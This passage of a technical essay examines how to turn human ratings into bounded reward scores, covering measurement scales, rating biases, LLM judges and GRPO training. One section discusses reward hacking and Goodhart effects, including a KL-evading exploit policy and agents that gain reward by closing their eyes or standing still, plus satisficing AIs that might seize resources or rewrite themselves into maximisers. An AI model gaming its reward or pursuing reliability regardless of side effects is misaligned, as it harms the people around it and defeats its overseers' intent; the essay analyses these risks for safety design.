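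If people rate the pass-or-fail models at least as highly on both sets of criteria, StepFun's strict rule is the better choice, even if the middle grade carries some information. If the three-grade models do better, low agreement on "partly met" isn't a good reason to drop that grade. It seems most likely that pass-or-fail scoring will be enough for facts and that three grades will work better for qualities such as clarity.

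## Whether human ratings measure amounts or only order

Using people's average rating as the target for a satisfaction score assumes that the sizes of the gaps between ratings are meaningful. If a rater means only that a 6 is better than a 4, the gap between them has no fixed size for a satisfaction function to match.

### Stevens's argument and the replies

Stevens wrote his 1946 paper after a British committee had debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured and failed to agree. He proposed that a statistic suits a scale only if its result still holds after every transformation that leaves the scale intact.

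Suppose three people each rate two robots out of 10. Robot A gets 5, 5 and 5, and robot B gets 2, 2 and 9. Robot A has the higher average, 5 against 4.3. Squaring every rating keeps the ratings in the same order but gives robot B the higher average, 29.7 against 25. If ratings measure only order, the squared numbers represent the raters' judgments as well as the original ones do, so the averages can't show which robot is better. The median ranks robot A higher both before and after squaring.

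For an interval scale, Stevens also requires a way to establish that two differences are equal. Bisection provides one because people compare the improvements directly. Rating each outcome from 0 to 10 doesn't, so the ratings alone can't show whether the sizes of the gaps between them are meaningful. A designer can test this by asking people which of two improvements is larger and checking whether the gaps between their ratings predict the answers.

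Stevens thought that most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal, but he didn't want to ban averaging them and acknowledged that it often gave useful results. The error from averaging depends on how unequal the scale's intervals are.

His critics thought that even this was too strict. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, retell Frederic Lord's story about a professor accused of selling unusually low football shirt numbers to the first-year team. Shirt numbers only label players, but a statistician averages them to test the accusation. The average is useful because the accusation is about the numbers themselves. Likewise, averaging ratings is appropriate when the question is what average rating a robot will get. A designer who wants to know how satisfied people are must also establish how ratings relate to satisfaction.

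John Tukey objected that Stevens's categories are absolute, so data that fall slightly short of an interval scale are treated as only ordered. Louis Guttman argued that researchers should first decide which error they want to minimise and then choose the statistic accordingly. In reinforcement learning, the choice of method usually determines this, because training maximises an expected score. Anyone who uses ratings as rewards is therefore already treating them as amounts.

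Other critics used simulations to argue that the distinction between ordinal and interval scales hardly matters for typical data. Velleman and Wilkinson, who share their conclusion, call some of these arguments ad hoc. The simulations also concerned standard statistical tests, which can correctly detect that people prefer one robot to another even if the spacing of the ratings is too inaccurate for choosing between a safe stop and a gamble.

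### What averaging grades can get wrong

Psychologists routinely average ratings. For *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) searched three leading journals for articles that mentioned Likert scales, which offer a row of ordered answers. Every article that analysed ordinal data treated the answers as evenly spaced numbers. *Ordinal Models*, an introduction to methods that don't assume even spacing, gives the number of such articles as 68.

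Liddell and Kruschke show that researchers who treat ordinal ratings as amounts may find a difference that doesn't exist, miss one that does, or put two groups in the wrong order. A graph in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* shows how all three errors can arise when opinions are more spread out in one group than in another.

An invented example with four chatbot answers shows the effect. Each rater has a hidden level of satisfaction, drawn from a normal distribution, and gives one of five grades. The cutpoints between grades are evenly spaced, at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The last column shows the average grade after the grades are converted to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

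| Answer | Mean hidden satisfaction | Standard deviation | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| B | 1.5 | 3 | 0.68 |
| C | 2.0 | 3 | 0.73 |
| D | 3.6 | 3 | 0.87 |

Answers A and B have the same hidden mean but different average grades. Answer C has a higher hidden mean than A but a lower average grade, and answer D's much higher hidden mean doesn't show in its average grade. Recruiting more raters wouldn't change any of these numbers. Liddell and Kruschke show that averaging several ordinal questions doesn't solve the problem either. They recommend ordered-probit models, a form of ordinal regression with normally distributed errors. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) provide a tutorial.

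These are not obviously errors for a satisfaction function. Answer C has a high hidden mean because some raters' enthusiasm goes far beyond the top cutpoint and outweighs other raters' strong dislike. If the top grade means "fully met", a score that stops at 1 should ignore that extra enthusiasm, and A should score higher than C. The extra enthusiasm is also partly an assumption, since the raters only ticked the top grade and the rest comes from assuming a normal distribution. Average grades are therefore easier to defend as satisfaction scores than as measurements of an unlimited feeling, though they still depend on the values assigned to the middle grades.

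### How the other outcomes change a rating

A rating also depends on what else the rater has seen. In the 1960s the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed range–frequency theory, which treats a rating $J$ as a weighted average of two quantities:

$$J = wR + (1-w)F$$

The range value $R$ is the item's position between the worst item in the set, at 0, and the best, at 1. The frequency value $F$ is the share of the other items that are worse. The weight $w$ sets how much $R$ and $F$ each count.

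People place the half-metre stop midway between a 2 m stop and a 0.1 m stop, so $R = 0.5$. If 80 per cent of the other stops in a session are worse, a viewer who weights $R$ and that share equally rates the half-metre stop $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.65$. In a session with the same best and worst stops, but where only 20 per cent of the others are worse, the rating falls to 0.35.

The gaps between ratings change too. The ratings of two stops with range values of 0.4 and 0.6 differ by $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.40$ if 60 per cent of the session's stops fall between them, but by only 0.15 if 10 per cent do.

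Within a session, ratings keep the stops in the right order, because a better stop has both a higher range value and a higher frequency value. Pooling sessions can put them in the wrong order. A stop with a range value of 0.6 gets a rating of 0.40 if only 20 per cent of the other stops in its session are worse. The half-metre stop was worse but got 0.65, because most of the others in its session were poor.

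None of this implies that people perceive only order. The range value is an amount, and if the theory holds, a designer can recover it:

$$R = \frac{J - (1-w)F}{w}$$

The two ratings of the half-metre stop differ by 0.30 and its frequency values differ by 0.60, so $1-w = 0.5$. The formula then gives a range value of 0.5 in both sessions. A simpler remedy is to show people outcomes spread evenly over the range of satisfaction, much as Ericsson did for speech quality. $R$ and $F$ are then nearly equal, so the weights hardly matter. The designer needs a rough first set of ratings to choose evenly spread outcomes.

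The correction is appropriate only if the other stops change how people use the numbers. Someone who has just watched twenty perfect stops may really be less satisfied with a half-metre error. In that case 0.35 is an accurate report, and the stop has no single correct score. The designer should then collect ratings where people will use the robot, with the mix of good and bad stops they would normally see.

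### Anchoring vignettes

Raters also disagree about what the grades mean. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, quote an example from the economist Amartya Sen. People in Kerala live longer than people in any other Indian state, but they report the most illness. In Bihar, where lives are short and medical care is poor, people report the least. Ranking the states' health by these answers would put them almost in reverse order.

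King and colleagues correct for this with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented people. Every respondent rates these people and themselves on the same scale. In one example, respondents rate how much say people have in government. Alison's neighbours support a candidate who has promised clean water and is about to win. Jane thinks it would be futile to vote for a party that has made the same promise. Moses can't vote and suffers in silence. Moses has the same amount of say whoever reads about him, so if respondents rate him differently, they are using the scale differently.

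The simplest correction records only where each respondent's self-rating falls among their ratings of the vignettes. Three vignettes give seven positions, counting ties, from below the lowest to above the highest. The same method works for chatbot answers if everyone rates three fixed sample answers as well as the new one.

| Rater | Poor sample | Middling sample | Good sample | New answer | Position of new answer |
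|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 3 of 7 |
| Strict | 1 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 of 7 |

The lenient rater gives the new answer the higher number but places it below the middling sample. The strict rater places it above.

King and colleagues tried the correction on 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico in 2002. Before correction, the Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than the Mexicans, although Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election and nothing comparable had happened in China. The correction reversed the order, and 40 per cent of the Chinese respondents rated themselves below Moses. The corrected order is much more believable, although the samples came from a few provinces and no independent measure of political influence exists to check it.

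The method assumes that respondents use the grades in the same way for the vignettes as for the thing being measured, and that everyone perceives a given vignette alike, apart from random error. The second assumption is harder to defend for satisfaction, because how satisfactory a half-metre stop is depends on who is judging, whereas Moses's lack of influence is a fact about Moses. The correction can therefore remove genuine disagreement, as shared anchors can. Samples whose place on the scale follows from the objective itself are safer, such as an answer that leaves out everything the user asked for.

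Rating the samples also takes time. King and colleagues offer a statistical version in which only some respondents have to rate the vignettes, and which predicts everyone's cutpoints from their recorded characteristics. In the simple version, the corrected positions are only ordinal, so the gap between positions 3 and 5 may not equal the gap between 5 and 7. To turn positions into satisfaction scores, the designer must first place the samples themselves between 0 and 1, for example by bisection.

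### Ratings tested against comparisons

Comparisons avoid the problem of differing scales, but the experiments by Shah and colleagues and by White and colleagues left it unclear whether people find comparisons easier than ratings. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2024), cited in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), found that ratings and rankings can imply inconsistent preferences, for people as well as language models. Whether designers ask for ratings or rankings can therefore affect which answer they think people prefer.

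Tripathi and colleagues tested whether style affects language-model judges' preferences when it shouldn't. They recorded which answer the judge preferred in pairs from MT-Bench. They then had another model rewrite the losing answer in a different style, with instructions not to change the facts, and the judge evaluated the pair again. The judge compared the two answers directly in one version of the test and scored each separately from 1 to 7 in the other. The table shows how often the judge switched its preference to the rewritten answer, averaged over four judges.

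| Change to the losing answer | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 9.0% | 35.5% |
| Wordier and more complex | 9.3% | 35.2% |
| More flattering | 9.7% | 34.9% |

The judges also found it hard to call a tie in direct comparisons. In a second test, they were supposed to assess only whether answers followed the prompt's formatting instructions, and both answers followed all of them. When the judges scored the answers separately, the scores tied in 85 to 93 per cent of cases. When they compared the answers directly, they declared a tie only 2 to 7 per cent of the time, although they were given that option.

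Stability alone doesn't make separate scores better. A judge that gave every answer a 4 would be consistent but useless. Coarse scores can hide small changes in judgement, as merging grades does.

The formatting test partly answers this objection, because a program could check which answer followed the instructions. When one answer broke some of them, direct comparisons and separate scores both usually identified the better answer. After the researchers made the faulty answer more assertive, direct comparisons became much less accurate, especially when it broke only one or two of the three instructions. Separate scores stayed about as accurate, so they reflected real differences in quality rather than tone. The MT-Bench results are weaker evidence, because some users might reasonably prefer a more confident answer when the question is open-ended.

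Comparisons don't always produce a consistent order either. In a test on another dataset, a small Llama 3 judge preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C, in 10.8 per cent of samples, and a larger one did so in 7.6 per cent. No set of scores can reproduce this pattern. Context can also change the order of answers, as well as their spacing. When the judges ranked three answers at once, replacing one reversed the order of the other two in 7 to 17 per cent of cases, depending on the judge and the position of the replaced answer.

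All these judges were open-weight models released in 2024, and Tripathi and colleagues tested no human raters. The results are a good reason to have a language-model judge score each answer separately, but they don't contradict Shah and colleagues' finding that people order items more accurately by comparing them.

### Training on both kinds of judgement

A reward model can also learn from ratings and comparisons together. Adding the Bradley–Terry loss directly to a loss for ratings creates a conflict, because the two can imply very different gaps between answers. If the original answer beats the misspelled copy 95 per cent of the time and the dangerous answer 99 per cent of the time, the Bradley–Terry model puts the copy 64 per cent of the way from the original to the dangerous answer. If people rate the original 0.80, the copy 0.75 and the dangerous answer 0.05, the ratings put the copy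 only 7 per cent of the way.

A designer could avoid the conflict by using comparisons only for order:

$$L = \sum_i (s_i - \bar r_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_{(a,b)} \max(0,\; s_b - s_a)$$

Here $s_i$ is the model's score for answer $i$, $\bar r_i$ is its average rating, $a$ is the answer that people preferred in each pair, and $\lambda$ sets how much the comparisons count. The first term pulls each score towards the average rating. The second term is 0 when the preferred answer has the higher score, so it corrects the order without pushing the scores further apart. If the model scores the misspelled copy 0.78 and the original 0.76, the penalty for that pair is $0.02\lambda$.

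All the spacing in this design comes from the ratings, so it can't help if that spacing is meaningless.

### What an ordinal score can still do

Suppose the pessimists are right and ratings carry only order. A satisfaction score would still have some uses.

| Use of the score | Is order enough? |
|---|---|
| Choosing the best of several answers to a prompt | Yes |
| Reporting the share of outcomes that people call at least "OK" | Yes |
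| Taking the lower of two objectives' scores | Yes, if each grade means the same for both |
| Saying that a gain from 0.4 to 0.6 equals one from 0.6 to 0.8 | No |
| Averaging over chance, time steps or prompts | Only in special cases |
| Training a language model with a KL penalty | No |

The share in the second row has a clear meaning even if the grades only give an order. If 60 per cent of people call an outcome at least "OK", then 0.6 is the chance that a randomly chosen person would accept it. Such shares can validly be averaged over many runs. But the share doesn't measure how satisfied people are, and it depends on which grade the designer picks as the cutoff.

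Training with a KL penalty depends on how far apart the scores are, even for a single prompt, because the best policy weights each answer's starting probability by $\exp(u/\kappa)$, where $u$ is the answer's score and $\kappa$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\kappa = 0.1$, scores of 0.6 and 0.8 raise the better answer's probability relative to the other's by a factor of 7.4. Squaring the scores keeps their order but increases that factor to 16.4.

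If one policy does at least as well as another at every cutoff, no choice of numbers for the grades can reverse the order of their averages. Statisticians call this condition stochastic dominance. Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, recommend testing for it before comparing averages. In one of their invented examples, students report more sadness than Marines on average, but 30 per cent of the Marines are always sad, compared with 20 per cent of the students. Assigning a high enough number to "always sad" would give the Marines the higher average.

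The two policies for the stopping robot have the same problem. In the ordinal-regression example, 100 people graded each stop "bad", "OK" or "good". If the bold policy has a 0.7 chance of a perfect stop, the two policies compare as follows under those grades.

| Policy | At least "OK" | "Good" |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious, always 0.5 m | 80% | 20% |
| Bold, 0.1 m or 2 m | 71% | 63% |

Neither policy is ahead at both cutoffs, so the choice depends on how much an "OK" is worth. Let "bad" count as 0, "good" as 1 and "OK" as $v$. The cautious policy averages $0.20 + 0.60v$ and the bold one $0.63 + 0.078v$, so the cautious policy scores higher only if $v$ is above 0.82. People who can't say whether an "OK" is worth 0.4 or 0.6 can therefore still choose the bold policy. If the bold policy's chance of a perfect stop falls to 0.4, the threshold drops to 0.30, and the designer needs to know only whether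 $v$ is above or below that.

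## What a bounded score does under optimisation

Even if people agree on what an "OK" is worth, and a designer draws a curve that matches their ratings at every distance from the target, that curve can still make a poor reward. People use a score to judge how good an outcome was, but training uses it to determine which changes in behaviour are improvements. An accurate curve may provide almost no information about that.

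### Why a robot 5 m away learns so little

Training makes an action more likely when it leads to a higher score than the policy's other attempts. Saturation removes those differences. Take the squared exponential that gives the half-metre stop a score of 0.5:

$$s(e) = \exp(-e^2/0.36), \qquad s'(e) = -\frac{2e}{0.36}\,s(e)$$

At 0.5 m the slope is $-2.78 \times 0.50 \approx -1.39$ per metre, so stopping 1 cm closer raises the score by about 0.014. At 2 m the slope is $-11.1 \times 0.000015 \approx -0.00017$ per metre, so stopping 1 cm closer raises the score by about 8,000 times less. At 5 m the score itself is about $7 \times 10^{-31}$. If a robot's early attempts all end 4 to 5 m away, they all score practically 0, and training can't favour the better ones.

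Better calibration can't fix the flatness near 0, because people call every stop beyond 2 m a failure and a score near 0 is correct there. Flatness near 1 does less harm, because a robot that already stops within 0.1 m has nothing left to learn about this objective.

A flat stretch matters only if nearly all the attempts land on it. In *Beyond Inference-Time Search*, Massoudi, Apaza and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write programs that choose the most valuable set of items under strict rules. The main part of the reward was 0 for any solution that broke a rule, however close it came to being valid. They also tried a softer version that subtracted a fixed penalty for each violation. Over three training runs, the model produced valid solutions 97.8 per cent of the time with the strict version and 57.4 per cent with the soft one. The strict version worked because about 86 per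 cent of the groups of 64 attempts already contained a valid solution that training could reinforce, whereas a robot that never gets within 4 m of the mark has no successes to learn from.

Thresholds can cause the same trouble in language models. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to find bad outputs so that the main model could learn to avoid them. Training the second model only on whether a reward fell below a threshold worked worse than weighting outputs by an exponential function of the reward. They suspect that the threshold gave no signal when no sampled output crossed it, though they tested this only briefly.

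### Three ways to restore the slope

The simplest remedy is a wider curve. The table compares the original with a squared exponential of width 3 m and with the DeepMind Control Suite's reciprocal shape. The reciprocal curve is 1 up to 0.1 m and $s(e) = 1/(1+(e-0.1)/0.4)$ beyond that, so it falls to 0.5 at 0.5 m.

| Curve | Score at 0.5 m | Score at 2 m | Gain from moving from 5 m to 4 m |
|---|---|---|---|
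| Original, width 0.6 m | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Squared exponential, width 3 m | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Reciprocal | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

The wide curve gives the distant robot a clear direction but scores a two-metre failure at 0.64. The reciprocal curve compromises by keeping the half-metre anchor but missing the one at 2 m. With either curve, the designer has changed what the score means to make it easier to optimise.

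Using curves in stages makes that change temporary. The robot trains on a wide curve until most of its attempts end within about a metre, then finishes training on the calibrated one. If the designer switches too soon, the robot is back on the flat part of the calibrated curve. KungfuBot similarly shrinks the width of its curve during training.

A separate shaping reward leaves the satisfaction score alone and adds a second number for progress. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to do this without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every position $x$ a potential $\Phi(x)$, and a step from $x$ to $x'$ earns an extra

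$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(x') - \Phi(x).$$

For the stopping robot, let the potential be minus the distance to the mark in metres, let $\gamma = 1$, and set the potential to 0 once the run is over. Driving from 5 m to 0.5 m gives a shaping reward of 4.5, and ending the run there adds 0.5. Driving from 5 m to 2 m gives 3, and ending there adds 2. Both runs total 5, so the shaping reward can't make one stopping place better than another. It only gives the robot some of that reward earlier, as it approaches the mark.

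That last property limits its use. Early rewards can help an algorithm that learns the value of each step from the steps just after it, but an algorithm that uses only the total reward for a run gets 5 every time and learns nothing from it.

Many shaping rewards have no such guarantee. Massoudi and colleagues gave 30 per cent of the reward's weight to format and working code. They also added a bonus for one kind of program structure, which faded during training, and a penalty for a shortcut. Without the structural terms, the share of valid solutions fell to 74.8 per cent and varied widely between runs. But a program could earn some of the shaping reward without solving the problem, so the total wasn't a satisfaction score.

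Of these remedies, only a separate shaping reward keeps the score's meaning throughout training, provided that the designer records the two numbers separately.

### How a ceiling limits reward hacking

Although the bounds cause problems, they also protect against errors in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is an output's true value and $X$ is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$ with $a > 0$, which makes huge errors rare but still too common to ignore.

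The usual safeguard is a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, but Kwa and colleagues prove that it can fail completely. If the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to 0 as you like, while its outputs are on average no more valuable than the starting model's.

The proof constructs such a policy. It behaves like the starting model, except that it raises the chance of a reward above $t$ from $q$ to $c/t$. Those outputs add at least about $c$ to the average, because each is worth more than $t$. The KL divergence is at most

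$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c}{t\,q},$$

which shrinks to 0 as $t$ grows if the tail is heavy. Suppose the chance of exceeding $t$ is $t^{-3}$, and let $c = 10$.

| Threshold $t$ | Chance before | Chance after | Added to the average reward | KL divergence, at most | Most a 0-to-1 score could gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | about 15 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in $10^{18}$ | 1 in 100,000 | about 15 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |

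With raw reward, the policy gains as much by exploiting one output in 100,000 as by exploiting one in 100, and it incurs a far smaller penalty. A score from 0 to 1 rules this out, because changing one output in 100,000 can't raise the average by more than 0.00001. With this score, no policy with a KL divergence of 0.0003 can raise the average by more than about 0.012.

The bound has to apply to each output before averaging. Kwa and colleagues show that putting a sigmoid around the average reward makes things worse, because the policy can get almost the full reward from a few extreme outputs and then optimise for a lower KL penalty. A commenter on the essay *Satisficers want to become maximisers* illustrates the difference with an AI that makes paperclips. If the AI caps the expected number at 9, a $10^{-100}$ chance of making $10^{101}$ paperclips gets the full score. If it caps the number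 in each outcome at 9 and then averages, the same gamble scores almost nothing.

Real reward models may not have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues sampled tens of thousands of token sequences and found that rewards in two open models looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for sequences with unusually high reward. Using the best one for 1 per cent of outputs would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. The theorem therefore describes a possible danger, and Kwa and colleagues don't claim that it explains the reward hacking seen so far.

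They think dependence between error and quality is a more likely explanation, and a ceiling can help with that too. In an example based on one of theirs, true value has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward is exact for outputs more than one standard deviation from the mean, but its error has a standard deviation of 2 for the ordinary outputs in between. If training keeps only outputs with a reward of at least 1, their true value averages 0.74. If it keeps only those with a reward of at least 3, the average drops to 0.34, because a larger share of them are ordinary outputs with large positive errors. A pass-or-fail score with its cutoff at 1 keeps the average at 0.74, because it scores all outputs above the cutoff equally. This fits with what Fu and colleagues saw in training, where a lower ceiling on the reward reduced hacking about as well as a stronger KL penalty.

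Bounding the score can also create an error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an AI that trades shares, where a few huge gains and losses account for much of the result. If losing a thousand dollars already scores 0, the AI has no incentive to avoid losing the whole fund. The ceiling is right only if people are fully satisfied once the score reaches 1, and the floor is right only if they don't care how much worse the outcome gets once the score reaches 0.

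The cap may also need to apply to the total reward instead of the reward per step, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out. For example, the Hopper robots that stood still collected about 1,000 points from a bonus of one point per step.

### Still pushing at the ceiling

Arbital's *Mild optimization* explains why an AI with a bounded score might keep optimising even after it has done well enough. Suppose an AI's utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Painting a second car adds nothing if the first is certainly pink. But the AI is never quite certain, so it prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success to one with a 0.999 chance. If using more energy always adds a little certainty, the AI has a reason to use all the energy it can get.

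The stopping robot has the same incentive on a smaller scale. If it could raise its chance of a perfect stop from 0.999 to 0.9999 by closing the corridor for an hour, its average score would rise by 0.0009, with no deduction for the inconvenience.

Satisficing is supposed to prevent this. The idea goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, whose *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes how people simplify decisions to suit their limited ability to compute. For example, someone selling a house may accept the first offer above a set price instead of searching for the best one. A bounded score has no such rule for when to stop searching, so a system that maximises it isn't satisficing in Simon's sense.

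Arbital considers an AI with a stopping rule that lets it carry out any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95. The rule permits modest plans but doesn't exclude extreme ones, since a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success also qualifies. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* adds that the easiest way for such an AI to reach its target can be to turn itself into a maximiser.

A commenter makes that argument precise with an example. Sally is a satisficer who wants an expected 9 paperclips. On a game show, she gets 8 if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, she can take 9 or refuse them and get 10. She would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would refuse the 9 and get 10, for an expected 9, so Sally has a reason to become a maximiser before the toss. Another commenter replies that she could choose her whole strategy in advance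 without rewriting herself. That seems right, but her behaviour in the game would be the same.

These arguments concern an AI that can find every plan and estimate each one's chance of success exactly. Current training methods are much less precise. Distinguishing a 0.999 success rate from a 0.9999 one would take more than 10,000 runs of each policy, and a penalty of 0.001 for blocking the corridor would outweigh the 0.0009 gain. Small gains in reliability can still be worthwhile. Zhao and colleagues note that a chatbot may answer billions of queries, so even a one-in-a-million failure rate matters. The danger is in what the system does to become more reliable if the score ignores side effects.

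A bounded score restrains a policy when training also includes a KL penalty. If the penalty has weight $\kappa$, the best policy weights each output by $\exp(u/\kappa)$, so a score $u$ between 0 and 1 can't make any output more than $\exp(1/\kappa)$ times as likely as it was before training. This limit is 7.4 times for $\kappa = 0.5$ but 22,000 times for $\kappa = 0.1$, so a weak penalty provides little protection. Raw reward has no such limit.

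MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which limits the optimisation directly. It picks at random from, say, the top 1 per cent of options instead of choosing the best one. No output is then more than 100 times as likely as under the starting policy, so a disaster that would have happened once in a million outputs happens at most once in 10,000. But if good outcomes are very rare under the starting policy, the quantilizer may miss most of them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the same trade-off for limits on an AI's capabilities, which reduce the harm from a faulty reward but also the good that the AI can do. The paper suggests designers keep correcting the reward as they watch the AI act.

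Capping a reward does not correct a wrong criterion. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no dirt and can earn that reward by closing its eyes. A cap makes this no harder. A cap can sometimes limit the damage. If a model earns credit for each fact in an answer, up to ten, it stops padding after ten facts, but it will still pad the answer to a question that needs only two.

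### What standardising a group of scores cancels

GRPO standardises the scores within each group of answers, which turns a score $s_i$ into an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\operatorname{sd}(s)},$$

where $\bar s$ is the group's average and $\operatorname{sd}(s)$ its standard deviation. If the designer replaces every score with $as_i + b$, with $a$ positive, the average becomes $a\bar s + b$ and the standard deviation becomes $a\operatorname{sd}(s)$. The $b$ cancels in the subtraction and the $a$ in the division, as *MO-GRPO* (2025) shows. Bending the curve is different, because no single $a$ and $b$ can undo it.

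| Scores of four answers | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| The same, squeezed into 0.96, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| The same, squared: 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 | −1.14, −0.62, 0.26, 1.50 |

The first two groups lead to identical updates, although one runs from poor to good and the other contains only excellent answers. Squaring the scores changes the updates and favours the best answer more strongly. *SetGRPO* (2026) shifted and rescaled the rewards of fixed groups of answers and confirmed that the training signal did not change.

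Calibrating the two ends of a score therefore has no effect on GRPO training, but the spacing of scores between them does. When a group has only two answers, the spacing has no effect either. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that the better answer gets 1 and the worse one −1 under any increasing curve, because standardisation keeps only the sign of the difference.

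Standardisation also weakens the ceiling. In a group of eight pass-or-fail answers with seven passes, the failure scores 0.875 below the average, and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.33 turns that into an advantage of −2.65. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that the division gives prompts whose answers nearly all pass or nearly all fail more influence than evenly split ones. If all eight answers pass, the standard deviation is 0 and the advantage is undefined, according to *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026), so the model can't learn anything from that group.

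*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) cites a proof that, for large groups, standardised training on pass-or-fail rewards maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the pass rate $p$. The slope of that function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. Raising the pass rate from 0.999 to 0.9999 therefore increases the function about as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.52. Arbital's worry about the last decimal places thus applies more strongly to GRPO than to an algorithm that maximises the plain average.

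A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division and keeps the subtraction. The squeezed group in the table would then produce updates 20 times smaller than those from the first group, which is what a designer would expect if they wanted training to slow down near the top of the scale.

The scale of a score also matters if the designer adds it to other rewards before standardising, because GRPO cancels the scale of the total but not the scale of one part relative to the rest. When Massoudi and colleagues changed only how they normalised the main score, the share of valid solutions fell from 97.8 to 70.4 per cent on average, with large differences between the three runs. MO-GRPO solves the scale problem by standardising each reward separately before adding them up.

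### When more becomes worse

A score with a ceiling gives no reward for increases past that point, but for some objectives further increases are harmful. A gripper can hold a glass too loosely or crush it, and a summary can be too short or too long. Such objectives need a score that peaks at the target and falls on either side, like Derringer and Suich's function for target values.

*Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) treats a desired temperature in this way, penalising the square of its distance from the target in either direction. By contrast, the paper's bounded curve for rewards that should be high, $1-\exp(-x)$, never stops rising, though it rises slowly. It gives 0.63 at $x=1$ and 0.95 at $x=3$, so a policy could still gain a little by raising $x$ from 3 to 10.

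If people want a 200-word summary and consider 100 or 300 words a failure, the score can rise linearly from 0 at 100 words to 1 at 200, then fall linearly to 0 at 300. A model that always writes 200 words scores 1, while one that writes 150 words half the time and 250 the other half has the same average length but scores 0.5. Training on this score therefore favours consistent length, which a reward for average length would not. If people don't care about the difference between 180 and 220 words, giving every length in that range a score of 1 avoids pushing the model towards needless precision.

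Peaked curves saturate on both sides. A model that starts by writing 1,000-word summaries scores 0 and gains nothing by cutting them to 900 words, so it needs the same remedies as the robot at 5 m. Designers who fit a curve to ratings must also collect ratings on both sides of the peak, and can't use a method that forces the curve to keep rising.

Derringer and Suich's formula allows a different exponent on each side of the peak, but the stopping robot's error $e$ is an unsigned distance, so an undershoot and an overshoot of the same size get the same score. To give an overshoot towards the glass door a lower score, the designer has to use the signed distance.

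A peak also discourages some excess that a ceiling allows. A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* suggests a utility of 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. An AI with this goal would have a reason not to build a paperclip maximiser, because that would overshoot the range. The essay's author replies that this AI is still a maximiser with a bounded utility function. The peak limits the number of paperclips, but not the effort the AI might put into making sure the number is right.

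### Replacing the reward with tests

If the curve that best describes success isn't the best one for learning, the designer can use separate functions for the two jobs. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke, AAAI 2026) uses two sets of test functions, both applied to a whole run. Pass-fail tests return 1 or 0 and define success. Indicative tests return a measurement, such as average speed, and guide learning. The aim is a policy whose runs pass every pass-fail test.

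The designer sets no weights. The method compares pairs of runs by a fixed procedure:

1. If both runs pass every test, they count as equal.
2. Otherwise, the run that passes more tests is better.
3. If they pass the same number, the method compares them test by test, starting with the one that earlier runs have passed least often.
4. If that doesn't separate them, it compares their measurements, starting with the one that seems least optimised so far.

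A neural network then learns to turn the measurements into a return that agrees with these comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry model. A second network divides the return among the steps of the run, and the policy trains on the resulting rewards. Because the measurements vary smoothly, they can still distinguish better attempts from worse ones when a robot fails every test.

Yu and colleagues prove that training brings the policy closer to success if runs that are closer to passing everything always get higher returns. They can't measure that closeness directly, so the procedure above is a sensible guess at it that the proof doesn't cover.

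They tried the method on simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite, with ten training runs per algorithm. In one task, a two-legged robot must run fast while keeping its torso upright and high enough. The benchmark's own reward is

$$\frac{3\,\text{stand} + \text{upright}}{4} \cdot \frac{5\,\text{move} + 1}{6},$$

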